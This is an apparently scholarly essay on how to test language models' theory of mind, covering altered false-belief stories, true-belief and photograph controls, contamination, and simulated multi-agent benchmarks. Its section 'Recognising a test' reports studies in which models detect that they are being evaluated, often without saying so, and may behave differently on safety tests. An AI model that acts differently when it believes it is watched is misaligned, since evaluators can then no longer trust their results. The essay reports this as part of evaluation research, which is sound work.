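| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | basket | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | basket | 99% |

Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than they would in an average. If a program gets 100 small products right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it scores about 99% but probably hasn't learned to multiply.

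This is persuasive as long as the altered item demands nothing new beyond the reasoning under test. Some of these items do demand something new, or are less clear than they look. The cat story still ends with the statement that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, even in the version where Mark has told him. When Sam can't read, she has no way of knowing that the bag holds popcorn. The sensible answer is that she has no idea what is in it, but a test that only compares "popcorn" with "chocolate" can't record that answer.

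### A larger stress test

Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, turned the idea into a dataset of 183 questions. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading his owner's body language.) The team wrote up to four altered versions of each Kosinski story, following Ullman's list, and a second author checked each version. The models saw one solved example from ToMi and then chose between answers. Each score below is an average over two questions per story, one about what the character thinks and one about what the character will do.

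GPT-4 (March 2023 version) scored 97.5% on the original moved-object stories, 83.3% when someone had told the character about the move, and 68.8% when the question was about the person who moved the object. It scored 0% both when the containers were transparent and when the objects were on top of the containers. An older GPT-3 model did much better on the last three versions, scoring 93.8% on questions about the person who moved the object, 66.7% with transparent containers and 71.4% with objects on top.

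In all four alterations, the right answer is the object's current location. A model that always named the original location would score 100% on the original stories and 0% on the altered ones. GPT-4's answers fit this rule for transparent containers and for objects on top, but not for the other two alterations, so it can't have followed the rule every time. The newer model seems to have been more influenced by the familiar plot than the older one, but the evidence is thin because the moved-object part has only 73 questions across all versions.

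Shapira and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to expect a surprise. Writers rarely tell stories in which someone puts an object down, sees where it is moved and finds it there.

### What the alterations demand

The best defence of the models is that the altered stories test more than theory of mind. To answer the transparent version, a model has to know that people can see through clear plastic, assume that Sam looks at the bag while she reads the label, assume that she recognises popcorn, and conclude that she believes what she sees rather than the label. A model that fails only to assume that Sam looks at the bag gets the same score as one that can't reason about beliefs at all.

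*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* added these steps to the story one at a time. The accuracy of GPT-4 (June 2023 version) rose from 20% to 40% when the story included the character looking at the container, and to 90% when it included her looking and recognising what is inside. Two further controls made it unlikely that any extra sentence would have the same effect. Accuracy was 27% when the character recognised "what it says" instead, and 56% when she "visualizes" the contents. GPT-3.5 reached only 54% with the most helpful sentence.

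This result rules out the explanation that GPT-4 failed earlier because it could only repeat the classic plot. The helpful version is no closer to the classic story than the version GPT-4 failed, so such a model shouldn't have improved so much. But the added sentence says that Sam recognises the popcorn, so the model no longer has to infer her belief from what she saw, and that inference is arguably a central part of theory of mind. The experiment shows that GPT-4 could use a fact about Sam's mind when the story stated it, but often failed to derive that fact by itself.

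The reply also uses results from people. Ullman assumed that anyone with theory of mind would find the altered stories easy. Strachan and colleagues gave them to 757 people in November 2023, and people failed on half of them. The researchers could not tell whether people and models were following the familiar script or overlooking physical facts such as transparency.

A failure on an altered story does not by itself prove that the ability is missing, since many adults fail these stories too. However, Hu and colleagues note that the models still did significantly worse than people. A lack of physical knowledge also doesn't explain every failure. A model doesn't need to know anything about plastic to infer that Mark thinks the cat is in the box where he put it, or that Sam believes her friend when the story says she does. Ullman also found that GPT-3.5 still erred when the story said that John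 looked carefully round the room.

Hu and colleagues recommend that testers list the extra demands of each test item and add controls for them. In the transparent-bag story, a tester could ask what anyone looking at the bag would see. If the model answers "popcorn" but still says that Sam believes the bag contains chocolate, the error isn't due to not knowing that people can see through clear plastic. The model may still have failed to assume that Sam looked at the bag.

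### True-belief controls

A model is unlikely to fail Ullman's story about Mark because of a mistake in physical reasoning, since the story changes only whose belief the question is about. A true-belief control, in which the character watches the move or hears about it, is similarly simple. If a test contains only false beliefs, a model that always names the original place gets full marks, and adding more false-belief stories will not reveal the problem.

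Researchers use the name "true-belief control" for several designs, and not all of them catch a model that always names the object's original place. In Strachan and colleagues' version, the second character moves a different object, so the first object stays where it was and that model passes. This version does catch a model that names the last place mentioned. The table compares three strategies that don't depend on what Sally knows.

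| Story | Right answer | Always the original place | Always the real place | Always the last place mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sally is away when Anne moves the marble to the box | basket | right | wrong | wrong |
| Sally watches Anne move it | box | wrong | right | right |
| Sally is away, and Anne moves a toy car to the box | basket | right | right | wrong |

Stories about mislabelled containers have the same problem. To make a true-belief version, Shapira and colleagues corrected the label, so that a bottle of beer is labelled "beer". The character then believes the label in both versions, and a model that always repeats the label gets both right. Most of the models they tested did well on these items, but this is weak evidence that the models tracked beliefs. A better control leaves the label wrong and lets the character look inside.

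Kosinski's final paper, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), used a much stricter design than his first. Each of 40 new tasks had one false-belief scenario, three closely matched true-belief controls, and a reversed version of all four. A model solved a task only if it answered all 16 prompts across the eight scenarios correctly. GPT-4 (June 2023 version) solved 75% of the tasks. GPT-3.5 (davinci-003) solved 20%, although the first paper had reported an average of 93%. The two papers used different stories, but the controls and all-or-nothing scoring probably explain much of the drop.

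If a model answers each prompt correctly with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, it solves a task with probability $p^{16}$:

$$0.98^{16} \approx 0.72, \qquad 0.90^{16} \approx 0.19$$

The 20% score could therefore reflect about 90% accuracy on individual prompts if errors were independent. Real errors tend to cluster in certain stories, which would put the accuracy per prompt below 90%. The scoring rule heavily penalizes occasional errors, but random guessing would solve only one task in 65,536.

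GPT-4's score of 75% shows that it doesn't always name the original place. That score is consistent with the 0% that Shapira and colleagues found with transparent containers, because a model can follow a story that states what a character has learned and still fail to work out what she can see.

### Why larger models can do worse on true beliefs

Recent reports that even reasoning models fail true-belief stories trace back to a study by Kouwenhoven and colleagues, in which larger models did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones. Young children, by contrast, find true beliefs easier, while adults do slightly worse on the true-belief versions of these stories. Reasoning training lowered true-belief accuracy further, at least when the models could not reason before answering.

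As described in the section on wording, the verb "thinks" makes models more likely to name the original place, which accounts for part of the pattern. But the pattern also appears, more weakly, with the neutral ending "goes to get the book from the". The last column of this table shows how often a model named the original place when the character missed the move, minus how often it did so when the character watched the move. These differences were calculated from the published accuracies of the base OLMo 2 models.

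| Parameters | False beliefs right | True beliefs right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4% | 100% | 4 points |
| 13 billion | 54% | 90% | 44 points |
| 32 billion | 83% | 75% | 58 points |

The smallest of these models has a perfect true-belief score because it almost always names the object's current location. That score is as uninformative as a perfect false-belief score from a model that always names the original location. The largest model gets fewer true-belief cases right, but its answers depend far more on what the character saw. "Larger models fail true-belief cases" is therefore an accurate summary of the scores but misleading about how well the models track what a character knows.

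Other tests don't show this pattern. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that true-belief tasks were the easiest for every Llama, Phi and Mistral model tested, while average scores on false-belief tasks stayed below 0.6. The two studies used different stories and scoring methods, and the direction of a model's bias seems to depend on such details. Since nobody can predict that direction, a tester needs both kinds of story, even when one looks too easy to be useful.

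### Photographs and signs

A model that passes matched false- and true-belief stories has kept track of something that depends on whether Sally watches. It may be tracking her belief, or it may be tracking any record that was once accurate and is now out of date, mental or not. Control stories that replace Sally's mind with a photograph or a notebook test for the second possibility.

Debbie Zaitchik's Polaroid story was the first well-known non-mental version of the false-belief task. In the early 1990s, psychologists found that many autistic children who failed false-belief tasks could correctly say where an object would be in a photograph taken before it was moved. Researchers took this as evidence that the children had difficulty specifically with minds, since both tasks seemed to need the same memory and ability to set aside present facts.

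Josef Perner and Susan Leekam objected that the photograph isn't false, because it correctly shows how things were, while Sally's belief is mistaken about how things are. A closer match is a sign that misrepresents the present, such as one that still directs visitors to the square after the market has moved to the car park. In some later studies, children who did well with false signs also tended to do well with false beliefs, and autistic children found the signs hard too. That would suggest a wider difficulty with anything that can misrepresent the world. But a sign isn't a fully non-mental control, because somebody put it up to tell people something, and a child may answer by thinking about that person.

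Nobody has settled what these controls isolate in children, and they raise further problems with language models. A model that always names the original place also passes the photograph task, so the photograph needs an up-to-date version as well:

| Record | Out of date: basket | Up to date: box |
|---|---|---|
| Sally's belief | She is away during the move | She watches the move |
| Photograph | Someone took it before the move | Someone took it after the move |
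| Note on the door | Nobody corrects it | Anne corrects it |

The questions in the belief and photograph versions should also match. "Where will Sally look?" requires predicting an action from a belief, a step that isn't needed to answer "Where is the marble in the photograph?" Asking where Sally thinks the marble is makes the comparison fairer.

If a model does equally well on all three rows, it may be tracking outdated records in general. That could still be a useful part of theory of mind, but the result gives no reason to think that the model treats Sally's belief differently from a note. If it does better on beliefs, it may have an ability specific to minds, or it may have read far more stories about Sally than about Polaroids. Psychologists testing four-year-olds can mostly disregard the second possibility. Only worse results on beliefs are easy to interpret. They suggest a difficulty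 specific to beliefs, because general demands such as memory should have lowered the other scores as much.

The scores also need room to differ. Hu and colleagues mention that GPT-4 reached 100% on belief stories from brain-imaging research, where outdated photographs are the usual control. A model with full marks on the belief stories can't do better on the photographs, and if it gets full marks on both, the tester needs harder versions of each.

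In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter about Kosinski's study, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) welcome his controls and ask for further ones, for example against associative learning. They relate such controls to research on animal minds, which often follows Morgan's Canon, the advice to explain behaviour by a simpler psychological process where one would do. They grant that the canon may lack justification, but warn that overlooking associative explanations is also a problem. Ullman is stricter and would start by strongly presuming that a model lacks theory of mind, because people readily see minds where there are none.

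### Paired conditions from a causal template

When researchers write all these versions by hand, small differences in wording easily creep in. BigToM, which Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues released in 2023, avoids much of this by building each story from a causal template. A language model fills in the parts:

1. a character wants something and holds an initial belief (Noor, a barista, wants to make a drink with oat milk and believes that her pitcher contains oat milk);
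2. an event makes the belief false (a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk);
3. the character perceives the event or doesn't;
4. a belief follows from this, and an action follows from the belief and the desire.

The tester then creates the conditions by changing one part of the story at a time. The story is a true-belief control if it includes "Noor sees the swap" and a false-belief story if it includes "Noor does not see the swap", while every other sentence stays the same. Replacing the swap with an unrelated event gives a control in which something happens but the initial belief remains correct. The tester can also choose which inference to test. They can state what Noor perceived and ask what she believes or what she will do, or state her action and ask what she must have believed.

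This is why Hu and colleagues count BigToM among the better designs for studying a model's computation. A model that has only learned how false-belief stories usually end has no obvious way to answer the question that requires inferring a belief from an action. According to their summary, GPT-4's answers followed the same pattern as people's across these links.

The template has its own weakness, because the sentence about what Noor saw is explicit and has nearly the same form in every story. A model could learn to pick the initial belief after "does not see" and the new one after "sees", without working out from the scene what she could have noticed.

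### The opposite bias in newer models

*MuSeToM* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, November 2026) makes that step harder. It takes 100 stories from BigToM and 120 from OpenToM and replaces the plain statement about seeing with a clue that reaches the character through one of six senses: sight, hearing, touch, smell, taste or awareness of the body's position. The models read all the clues as text. Some clues are strong enough to change the character's mind, as when Noor tastes the foam and finds it almond-like. Some are relevant but too weak, such as a carton of almond milk standing nearby, and others are unrelated to the belief. After three annotators judged every clue, 2,415 items remained.

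The older models in Ullman's and Shapira's tests tended to leave a character's belief unchanged when it should have changed. The models Chan and colleagues tested mostly made the opposite mistake, changing the belief when it should have stayed the same. When asked whether each clue would change the character's belief, MiniMax-M2.5, an open model from 2026, was the most accurate model overall at 86%, compared with 94% for three graduate students. But its accuracy was 46 percentage points lower on weak clues than on good ones. The gap was 61 points for GPT-OSS-120B and 69 for GPT-4o. When the models had to choose the character's final belief after a weak clue, they chose the new belief about half the time, kept the old one only about a quarter of the time, and otherwise said the character would be unsure.

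The matched pairs give the clearest result. In 138 groups, the story, initial belief, event and sense stayed the same, and only the strength of the clue varied. When one clue was good and the other weak, the models got both members of a pair right 26.7% of the time, little better than the 25% expected from random guessing. When the second clue was irrelevant, they got both right 47.4% of the time. The models were not guessing at random, because they said "yes" to most of the good clues.

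Some of these errors are debatable. A barista who notices almond milk beside her pitcher might well begin to doubt her belief, but the answer key counts the belief as unchanged even if her confidence drops. The annotators agreed fairly well (Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was between 0.74 and 0.78), but the human comparison group had only three people. The test also did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

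Differences in overall accuracy also don't show that models handle some senses better than others, because the mix of good, weak and irrelevant clues differed between the senses. Overall accuracy was highest for sight, at 75.6%, but models rejected weak visual clues less often (48.7%) than weak clues from taste (58.8%). When Chan and colleagues equalised the mix, taste scored higher than sight.

The change in direction matters more than the size of any one error. After the 2023 results, a tester might have looked only for models that stick to the original belief, and included only good clues. The newer models would have done well on that test, and their bias would have been missed. Matched conditions detect bias in either direction.

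### Contamination and training away

Controls become less informative once models have trained on them. Contamination means that test items, or close copies, are in a model's training data. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) says that GPT-4's training data probably included the published tests on which it did well.

It is hard to prove from outside that a model saw a test during training. Shapira and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on SocialIQa, a set of questions about social situations that has both a public test set and a secret one. They used 11 random samples of 100 questions from each set and found no significant difference between the two, a result they call inconclusive. A model can learn from similar material without having seen the test itself.

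Exposure to test data during training doesn't guarantee a high score either. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included test data from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. One BIG-bench test asks what follows from sentences such as "John knows that Ann thinks that there is milk in the kitchen". GPT-4 scored 43% on it, below the 63% it would have got by always giving the most common answer.

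Hu and colleagues treat "training away" as a special case of contamination, in which a single commercial product seems to improve under an unchanged name, rather than a newer model looking better than an older one. Writing new test items helps only briefly, because the company can train on the items researchers submit when they test the product. Ullman expected this to happen to his own alterations. He declined to provide a program for generating more, since developers could train on its output until the failures disappeared, without anyone learning what the model had acquired. In a footnote, he apologised to future researchers for publishing the examples.

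### Frozen models, new stories and new settings

Hu and colleagues' remedy is to test openly available models, whose weights stay the same after release, so they can't have trained on a test written later. A few models, such as OLMo 2, also have public training data, which Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched to confirm that none of their 192 stories was there. But the stories follow the Sally-Anne plot, which is surely familiar to any model trained on the internet, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues think that the 32-billion-parameter model may have learned it. To rule that out, someone would have to train a model on data without any such stories. Open models are also usually weaker than the best commercial ones, so results may not carry over to those.

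An alternative is to write new stories, as Strachan and colleagues did for each published test they used. They kept the logic of the original items, changed the content, and gave both sets to people as well as models. The human scores were needed to interpret the models' results. On the test of hints, LLaMA2-70B did better on the new items than on the old ones, but so did people, so the new items were probably just easier. On the faux pas test, people did slightly better on the new items and GPT-3.5 did worse. But GPT-3.5 had got almost none of the old items right, so its drop is weak evidence that it had relied on memory. All the models did about as well on new false-belief stories as on old ones, which makes it unlikely that they had memorised the exact wording.

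A program can write far more stories than a research team. ExploreToM, which Melanie Sclar and colleagues introduced in 2024, starts from a list of permitted actions: characters enter and leave rooms, move objects, tell each other things in private or in public, and secretly watch. Each action comes with rules for how it changes the facts and everyone's beliefs, so the program can work out the right answers. To find difficult stories, it tests the chosen model on unfinished ones, extends those that cause the most mistakes and abandons the others. A language model then turns the list of actions into more natural prose. On stories found this way, accuracy fell as low as 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B.

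Such numbers measure how badly a model does in the worst cases, not how often it fails. The search keeps stories the chosen model gets wrong, some of which may be ambiguous or just long and confusing. This also puts that model at a disadvantage against others tested on the same stories. A fairer comparison uses stories from the same generator without the search. People also need to check a sample of the hard stories. New stories can still share a shortcut, as the audit of ExploreToM showed, and once a generator is public, developers can train on as many of its stories as they like.

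The easiest control is to change the story's surface details, such as the names, the objects and the setting. If accuracy drops, and people find the new version no harder, the model had probably relied on familiar details. If accuracy doesn't drop, the model hasn't simply memorised the text, but it may still be relying on a familiar plot, since a submariner's wrench can be moved while he is away just as Sally's marble is. A change of setting therefore has to be combined with a change in what the character knows.

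Testers who have to use a commercial model can limit the effect of training on their test stories by writing a new batch of matched stories for each round and running it alongside the old batch. If the model improves on the old stories but not on the new ones, and both batches are equally hard for people, it was probably trained on the old ones.

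## Putting the model in a simulated situation

No matter how a tester alters a story, the model still reads all of it, including what the character misses. People rarely see everything in this way. Someone whose friend asks them to open a window knows only what they have seen and heard, and has to work out what the friend knows. A simulation can limit what a model knows in the same way. The tester prompts the model separately for each character, gives it only what that character has observed, and records what the character does.

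In a simulated situation, the characters really do know different things. Sally's own choice is still little evidence of social cognition, because she can simply go where she last saw the marble. It is better to test an agent that has to deal with someone whose knowledge differs from its own.

*Is this the real life?* (2024) compares three ways of producing such scenes. In the first, a single model knows every character's goals and secrets and writes the whole conversation at once. In the second, each character is a separate agent with private information. In the third, the agents are still separate but can read each other's secrets, so a tester can see how much of the difficulty comes from the hidden information and how much from the rest of the task.

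### Memories, a game master and turns

Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind, is one way to build these simulations. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) describes its structure, which is based on tabletop games like Dungeons & Dragons. Language models play the characters, and another language-model agent, the game master, runs the world.

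Each character has a long-term memory, which is a list of sentences recording what it has observed. The list soon gets too long for a prompt, so small routines called components search it and write short summaries, such as "Alice is at work". These summaries form the working memory $\mathbf{z}_t$. A formatting function $f^a$ turns them into a prompt, and the language model $p$ produces the next action:

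$$a_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^a(\mathbf{z}_t))$$

The game master has a working memory of its own, $\mathbf{z}^{GM}_t$. It reads the attempted action and writes an event statement, which settles what actually happened:

$$e_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^e(\mathbf{z}^{GM}_t), a_t)$$

In a Concordia version of the Sally-Anne task, one round might go like this:

1. Sally is out. Anne's agent writes "Anne moves the marble to the box".
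2. The game master checks that this is possible, records the event and updates the marble's location.
3. It sends Anne an observation and sends Sally nothing, because she wasn't there.
4. Sally comes back, and her agent acts on a memory that mentions only the basket.

The tester chooses which facts the game master must track exactly, such as money or votes. The game master can reject an action that breaks the rules, such as spending more than the agent has. Agents can describe any action or choose from a fixed list.

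Step 3 is a weak point because a language model determines what Sally noticed. If it mistakenly includes the move, she should look in the box, but her answer will be scored as wrong if the answer key still lists "basket". *SOTOPIA-S4* (2025) instead describes a message broker that controls which messages reach which agent.

### The window with the broken handle

Lombardi and Lenci used Concordia to run 200 simulations, 40 in each of five tasks. Each simulation has two characters with randomly drawn personality traits and ends with a remark that the listener can take literally or not: an indirect request, suggestion, refusal or threat, or sarcasm, hyperbole or a rhetorical question. The number of remarks of each kind is unclear, because they report eight items per kind, which would total more than 40 per task.

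The tasks differ in who knows about an obstacle. For the remark "Can you open the window?", the obstacle is a broken handle:

| Task | Speaker knows | Listener knows | Memory states what the other knows | Expected action by the listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | no | Say that the window can't be opened |
| 2 | yes | no | no | Try to open it |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | Say that the window can't be opened |
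| 4 | no | yes | yes | As in task 1 |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | Treat the remark as a real question about whether the window still opens |

In Tasks 1 to 3, the characters have only first-order beliefs, which are about the window. Tasks 4 and 5 add second-order beliefs, such as "Mark knows that Kyle knows that the window is broken". The model received one character's memories and observations, a question about what that character would do next, and four possible actions drawn from the different versions of the scene.

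Accuracy was low for every task and every kind of remark. Lombardi and Lenci found no clear pattern and no significant difference between first- and second-order tasks. They conclude that the model doesn't show abilities like theory of mind, and that earlier successes may have come from statistical patterns in the training data. They write "GPT-4" in their abstract, but they ran GPT-4o-mini in November 2024. That smaller model's poor results are weak evidence about how GPT-4 got its earlier scores.

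Once the characters had chosen their actions, the game master wrote down what happened and how it affected each character. GPT-4o-mini then rated how well these effects fitted the original scene on a scale from 1 to 5. The highest average rating was 2.11.

### What the low accuracy supports

A listener who never considers the speaker's beliefs could still do well on most of the window items. In tasks 1 to 4, the listener only has to recognize "Can you open the window?" as a conventional request and act on what they themselves know about the handle. Only task 5 requires them to consider what the speaker knows. So a model that could follow the scene but couldn't reason about minds should have passed the first four tasks and failed the fifth.

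Low accuracy on all five suggests a more general problem. The model may have overlooked the handle among the other memories, or the four options may have been hard to tell apart. Such failures would also explain why no pattern appeared. The argument is weaker for remarks such as sarcasm, which may require some reasoning about the speaker in every task.

The design contains a partial check that Lombardi and Lenci don't use in their discussion. The speaker also chose an action, and Lombardi and Lenci say this choice follows from the state of the world and requires no reasoning about the listener. If speakers did as badly as listeners, the format is the more likely cause of the listeners' poor results.

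They report no story-and-question version of the same scenes, no human scores, and no check that the listener could recall the broken handle. The first two are feasible. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) had models arrange who saw what, so that characters ended up with specified beliefs. They also wrote a question version of every task and gave the action version to 40 people. GPT-5 did about equally well in both versions of the false-belief tasks, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of passing were about eight times higher in the question version. The effect of an action format on performance evidently depends on the model.

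Human scores would be especially useful here, because some of the expected answers are debatable. In task 5, the listener might reasonably take the remark as a hint to repair the handle, or as a joke. Even someone who takes it as a real question could answer "no, the handle's broken", which is very close to the expected action in task 3. If people disagree about such items, a model's score on them mostly measures agreement with the authors.

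The 2.11 score measures the game master's writing, not the listener's choice. Two expert annotators checked the scores after the model had assigned them, which is less demanding than rating the texts blind. Lombardi and Lenci acknowledge that two annotators are too few to establish reliability and that self-rating risks circular reasoning. The ratings can still support the modest claim that many of the effects didn't fit the scene. In one case, a character had noticed his sister, but the game master dropped this detail when it condensed the scene into an event statement, and the effects it wrote next made no sense. That loss can't explain the low accuracy, because the characters had already chosen.

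It's also doubtful how much of this test was a simulation. The researchers wrote the beliefs into each character's memory, so no character had to find anything out, and the scored "action" was an answer to a multiple-choice question. Hiding one character's private information from the other is a real improvement on an ordinary story, but the format is otherwise close to a written test.

### FANToM: characters who leave, a reader who stays

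FANToM only partly puts the model in a simulated situation, because its characters come and go but the model reads the whole transcript. Kim and colleagues built 256 conversations and about 10,000 questions. For each fact that a character missed, they ask what that character believes about it, in both free-text and multiple-choice form. They also ask who has the information and who could answer a question about it. Both of these questions are asked once for a list of characters and again as a yes-or-no question about each character.

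All six question types depend on who was present, so a model that tracks this should answer the whole set correctly. Computer science students got 87.5% of 32 sets right, although they skipped the free-text and yes-or-no questions. When told to think step by step, GPT-4 got 26.6% of sets right in June 2023 and 14.8% in October. When models listed who knew a piece of information, they included people who had missed it more often than they left out people who had heard it.

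Scoring whole sets of questions makes lucky passes rarer but doesn't rule out shortcuts. A later audit found rules that answer many FANToM items. The model also only reads the conversations in FANToM, so its errors can't show whether it would confuse its own knowledge with someone else's while taking part in one.

### Minecraft and the counting of planks

For *SoMi-ToM*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recorded three AI agents working together in the video game Minecraft to make things such as boats and chests. In 15 of the 35 tasks, one agent secretly obstructed the others. The game reported the result of each action only to the agent that took it. The researchers then gave one agent's screenshots, dialogue and game reports to other models, which had taken no part in the game, and asked them what that agent or a teammate was carrying.

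People got 90.0% of these questions right. The best model, GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning, got 59.5%. Questions about the agent's own belongings offer a rough control, because they involve nobody else:

| | Own belongings | Teammate's belongings |
|---|---|---|
| People | 91.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning | 70.3% | 54.1% |

More than half of GPT-4o's shortfall on questions about teammates was already present on questions about itself. Many of the errors Fan and colleagues describe are in arithmetic and bookkeeping. For example, after an agent with 12 planks uses four to make a table, the model still counts 12.

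Even the extra errors on teammates are hard to interpret as failures of theory of mind. The questions are about what a teammate has, and the answer key comes from the game's inventory, so a model could answer all of them correctly without representing anything the teammate believes. A better question would be what Jack thinks Jane is carrying after she has used up her planks out of his sight.

### EnactToM: secrets and scarce messages

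In *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026), models act as two or more agents sharing a simulated house. Each agent has private information, has access to only some of the rooms, and can send only a few messages. One agent may know which cabinet an object belongs on while only another can reach it, so the first has to realise what its partner doesn't know and tell it in time. A task counts as solved when the objects end up in the right state. At the end, the researchers also ask each agent what another knows.

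During task generation, each candidate task was run with all the secrets revealed to everyone and rejected if the agents still failed. Without this check, 51% of the tasks were physically impossible even with full information. The check shows that a task can be done, but not that every model tested later has the navigation and planning skills to do it.

The benchmark has a standard and a hard set. This table gives average success per run for the four models with complete runs:

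| Model | Standard: tasks solved | Standard: belief questions | Hard: tasks solved | Hard: belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

Juneja and colleagues emphasise the hard set, where the seven models passed the belief questions 45.0% of the time on average, but none solved any task in all three attempts. They conclude that models can report what partners know but can't reliably act on it.

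The standard set fits that conclusion less well. On that set, both Gemini models solved tasks more often than they passed the belief questions. All seven models scored higher on the belief questions in the hard set than in the standard set, while most solved fewer tasks, so the hard set's questions were probably easier. The task generator also used earlier failures as examples 90% of the time for the hard set, compared with 80% for the standard set. The zero adds little information beyond the averages. A model that solves 8% of tasks on each attempt would solve the same task three times in a row about once in 2,000 tasks if its attempts were independent. The published percentages are consistent with about 40 tested tasks per set, although each full set has 150.

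The failures are more informative. The researchers examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor coordination of knowledge. In one, an agent told its partners which cabinet to use only after they had put the object on the wrong one. Poor navigation can't easily explain an error like that.

### A reader's own stake

*Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether taking part in a simulation helps. Pairs of models negotiated over five issues, each with a private table showing how many points every outcome was worth to it. The researchers then froze the transcripts and asked which issue mattered most to the partner. Models that had negotiated were correct 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Uninvolved readers of the same transcripts were correct 53.8% of the time, which was not significantly different from the negotiators' result.

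In another condition, the uninvolved reader had a private table of its own, and only that table was changed. The reader was right 66.6% of the time when its table matched the partner's priorities and 51.6% of the time when the table was inverted, although the partner's words and offers were identical. The model was partly attributing its own interests to the partner, which is the merging of viewpoints that the non-merging criterion is meant to expose. Private information doesn't remove that confound, and it can give the model a viewpoint of its own to merge with the partner's.

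The pairs reached agreement 96.2% of the time, but 76.6% of their deals missed the best outcome on the one issue where both sides wanted the same thing. Deals picked at random from those acceptable to both sides would have missed it about as often. A tester who read only the transcripts would probably have overlooked this weakness and rated the negotiators highly.

### What gets lost or added along the way

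Every extra step in a simulation is a chance to lose information. Suppose, as an invented example, that the fact about the handle has a 95% chance of surviving each summary, and that it passes through ten of them. The chance that it reaches the final decision is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

If the agent always reasons correctly when it has the fact, and otherwise guesses among four actions, its expected score is

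$$0.60 + 0.40 \times 0.25 = 0.70$$

The missing 30 points would look like a failure of social reasoning, even though the reasoning was perfect. Length alone can also lower scores. In FANToM, models did noticeably worse when given the whole conversation than when given only the relevant part, because they had to find that part first.

Descriptions of the characters can also change the answers. If a listener's randomly drawn traits make him disagreeable, he might refuse to touch the window, and the model's answer would be marked wrong even though it fits the character. Vezhnevets and colleagues warn that models may reproduce stereotypes of the people they play. They recommend varying details that shouldn't affect the results, to check that they don't, and making as few modelling choices as possible.

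A small simulation avoids many of these problems. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt et al., 2026) assigned each of two models a profession and asked them to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. It varied only which players, if any, knew the other's profession, so the game needed no game master or long memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated as expected nearly every time when at least one player knew the other's profession, but struggled when neither did. Weaker models often treated private knowledge as shared.

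### Recognising a test

A model may also recognise that the situation is a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or real use. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. According to the summary in *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), the best models reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks. Simulations resemble these agent transcripts more than they resemble chat.

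Xinning Li and colleagues repeated the exercise in September 2026 with newer tests and 12 models. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model in each company's series did best, so the strongest models of December 2026, which the study doesn't cover, may well score higher. However, such a test partly measures writing style. The identity of the model that wrote a real-use transcript accounted for 11% of the variance in how test-like the transcript seemed.

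A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Claude. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Yet spontaneous mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% with Opus 4.5 to 2.3% with Opus 4.6. Searching a model's written reasoning for phrases like "this looks like a test" therefore misses many cases.

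Researchers can also look for signs in a model's internal activity that it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on this activity could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models examined, with an AUROC above 0.7. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements showing these signs on about 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and in under 1% of real conversations with Claude.

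It is less certain whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Donnelly and colleagues describe some studies in which raising or lowering a model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour on safety tests, and others in which this had only small effects on its answers. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being evaluated so often that the results seemed unreliable.

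These figures come mostly from tests of safety and general ability, so how far they apply to theory of mind is a matter of judgement. A model that suspects a test might look for a trick and do better on false beliefs than it would in ordinary use. It might also put less effort into helping a partner it takes to be fictional. A model that recognises the particular test is probably a bigger problem than one that only recognises it is being tested. Vezhnevets and colleagues make this point about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game about cooperation that appears often in training data, and note that many researchers therefore disguise it as a different story. A Sally-Anne plot acted out by agents needs to be disguised too.

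Matched conditions partly control for a model recognizing that a scenario is artificial. If the version in which Sally watches the object being moved looks as artificial as the version in which she is away, recognition should affect both scores similarly and distort the difference between them less than it distorts either score.

### A checklist for simulated tests

1. Write down what each agent should know at every point. Use ordinary code to deliver the observations where possible, and compare the logs with the plan afterwards. Exclude runs in which an agent learned something it shouldn't have, and report how many there were.
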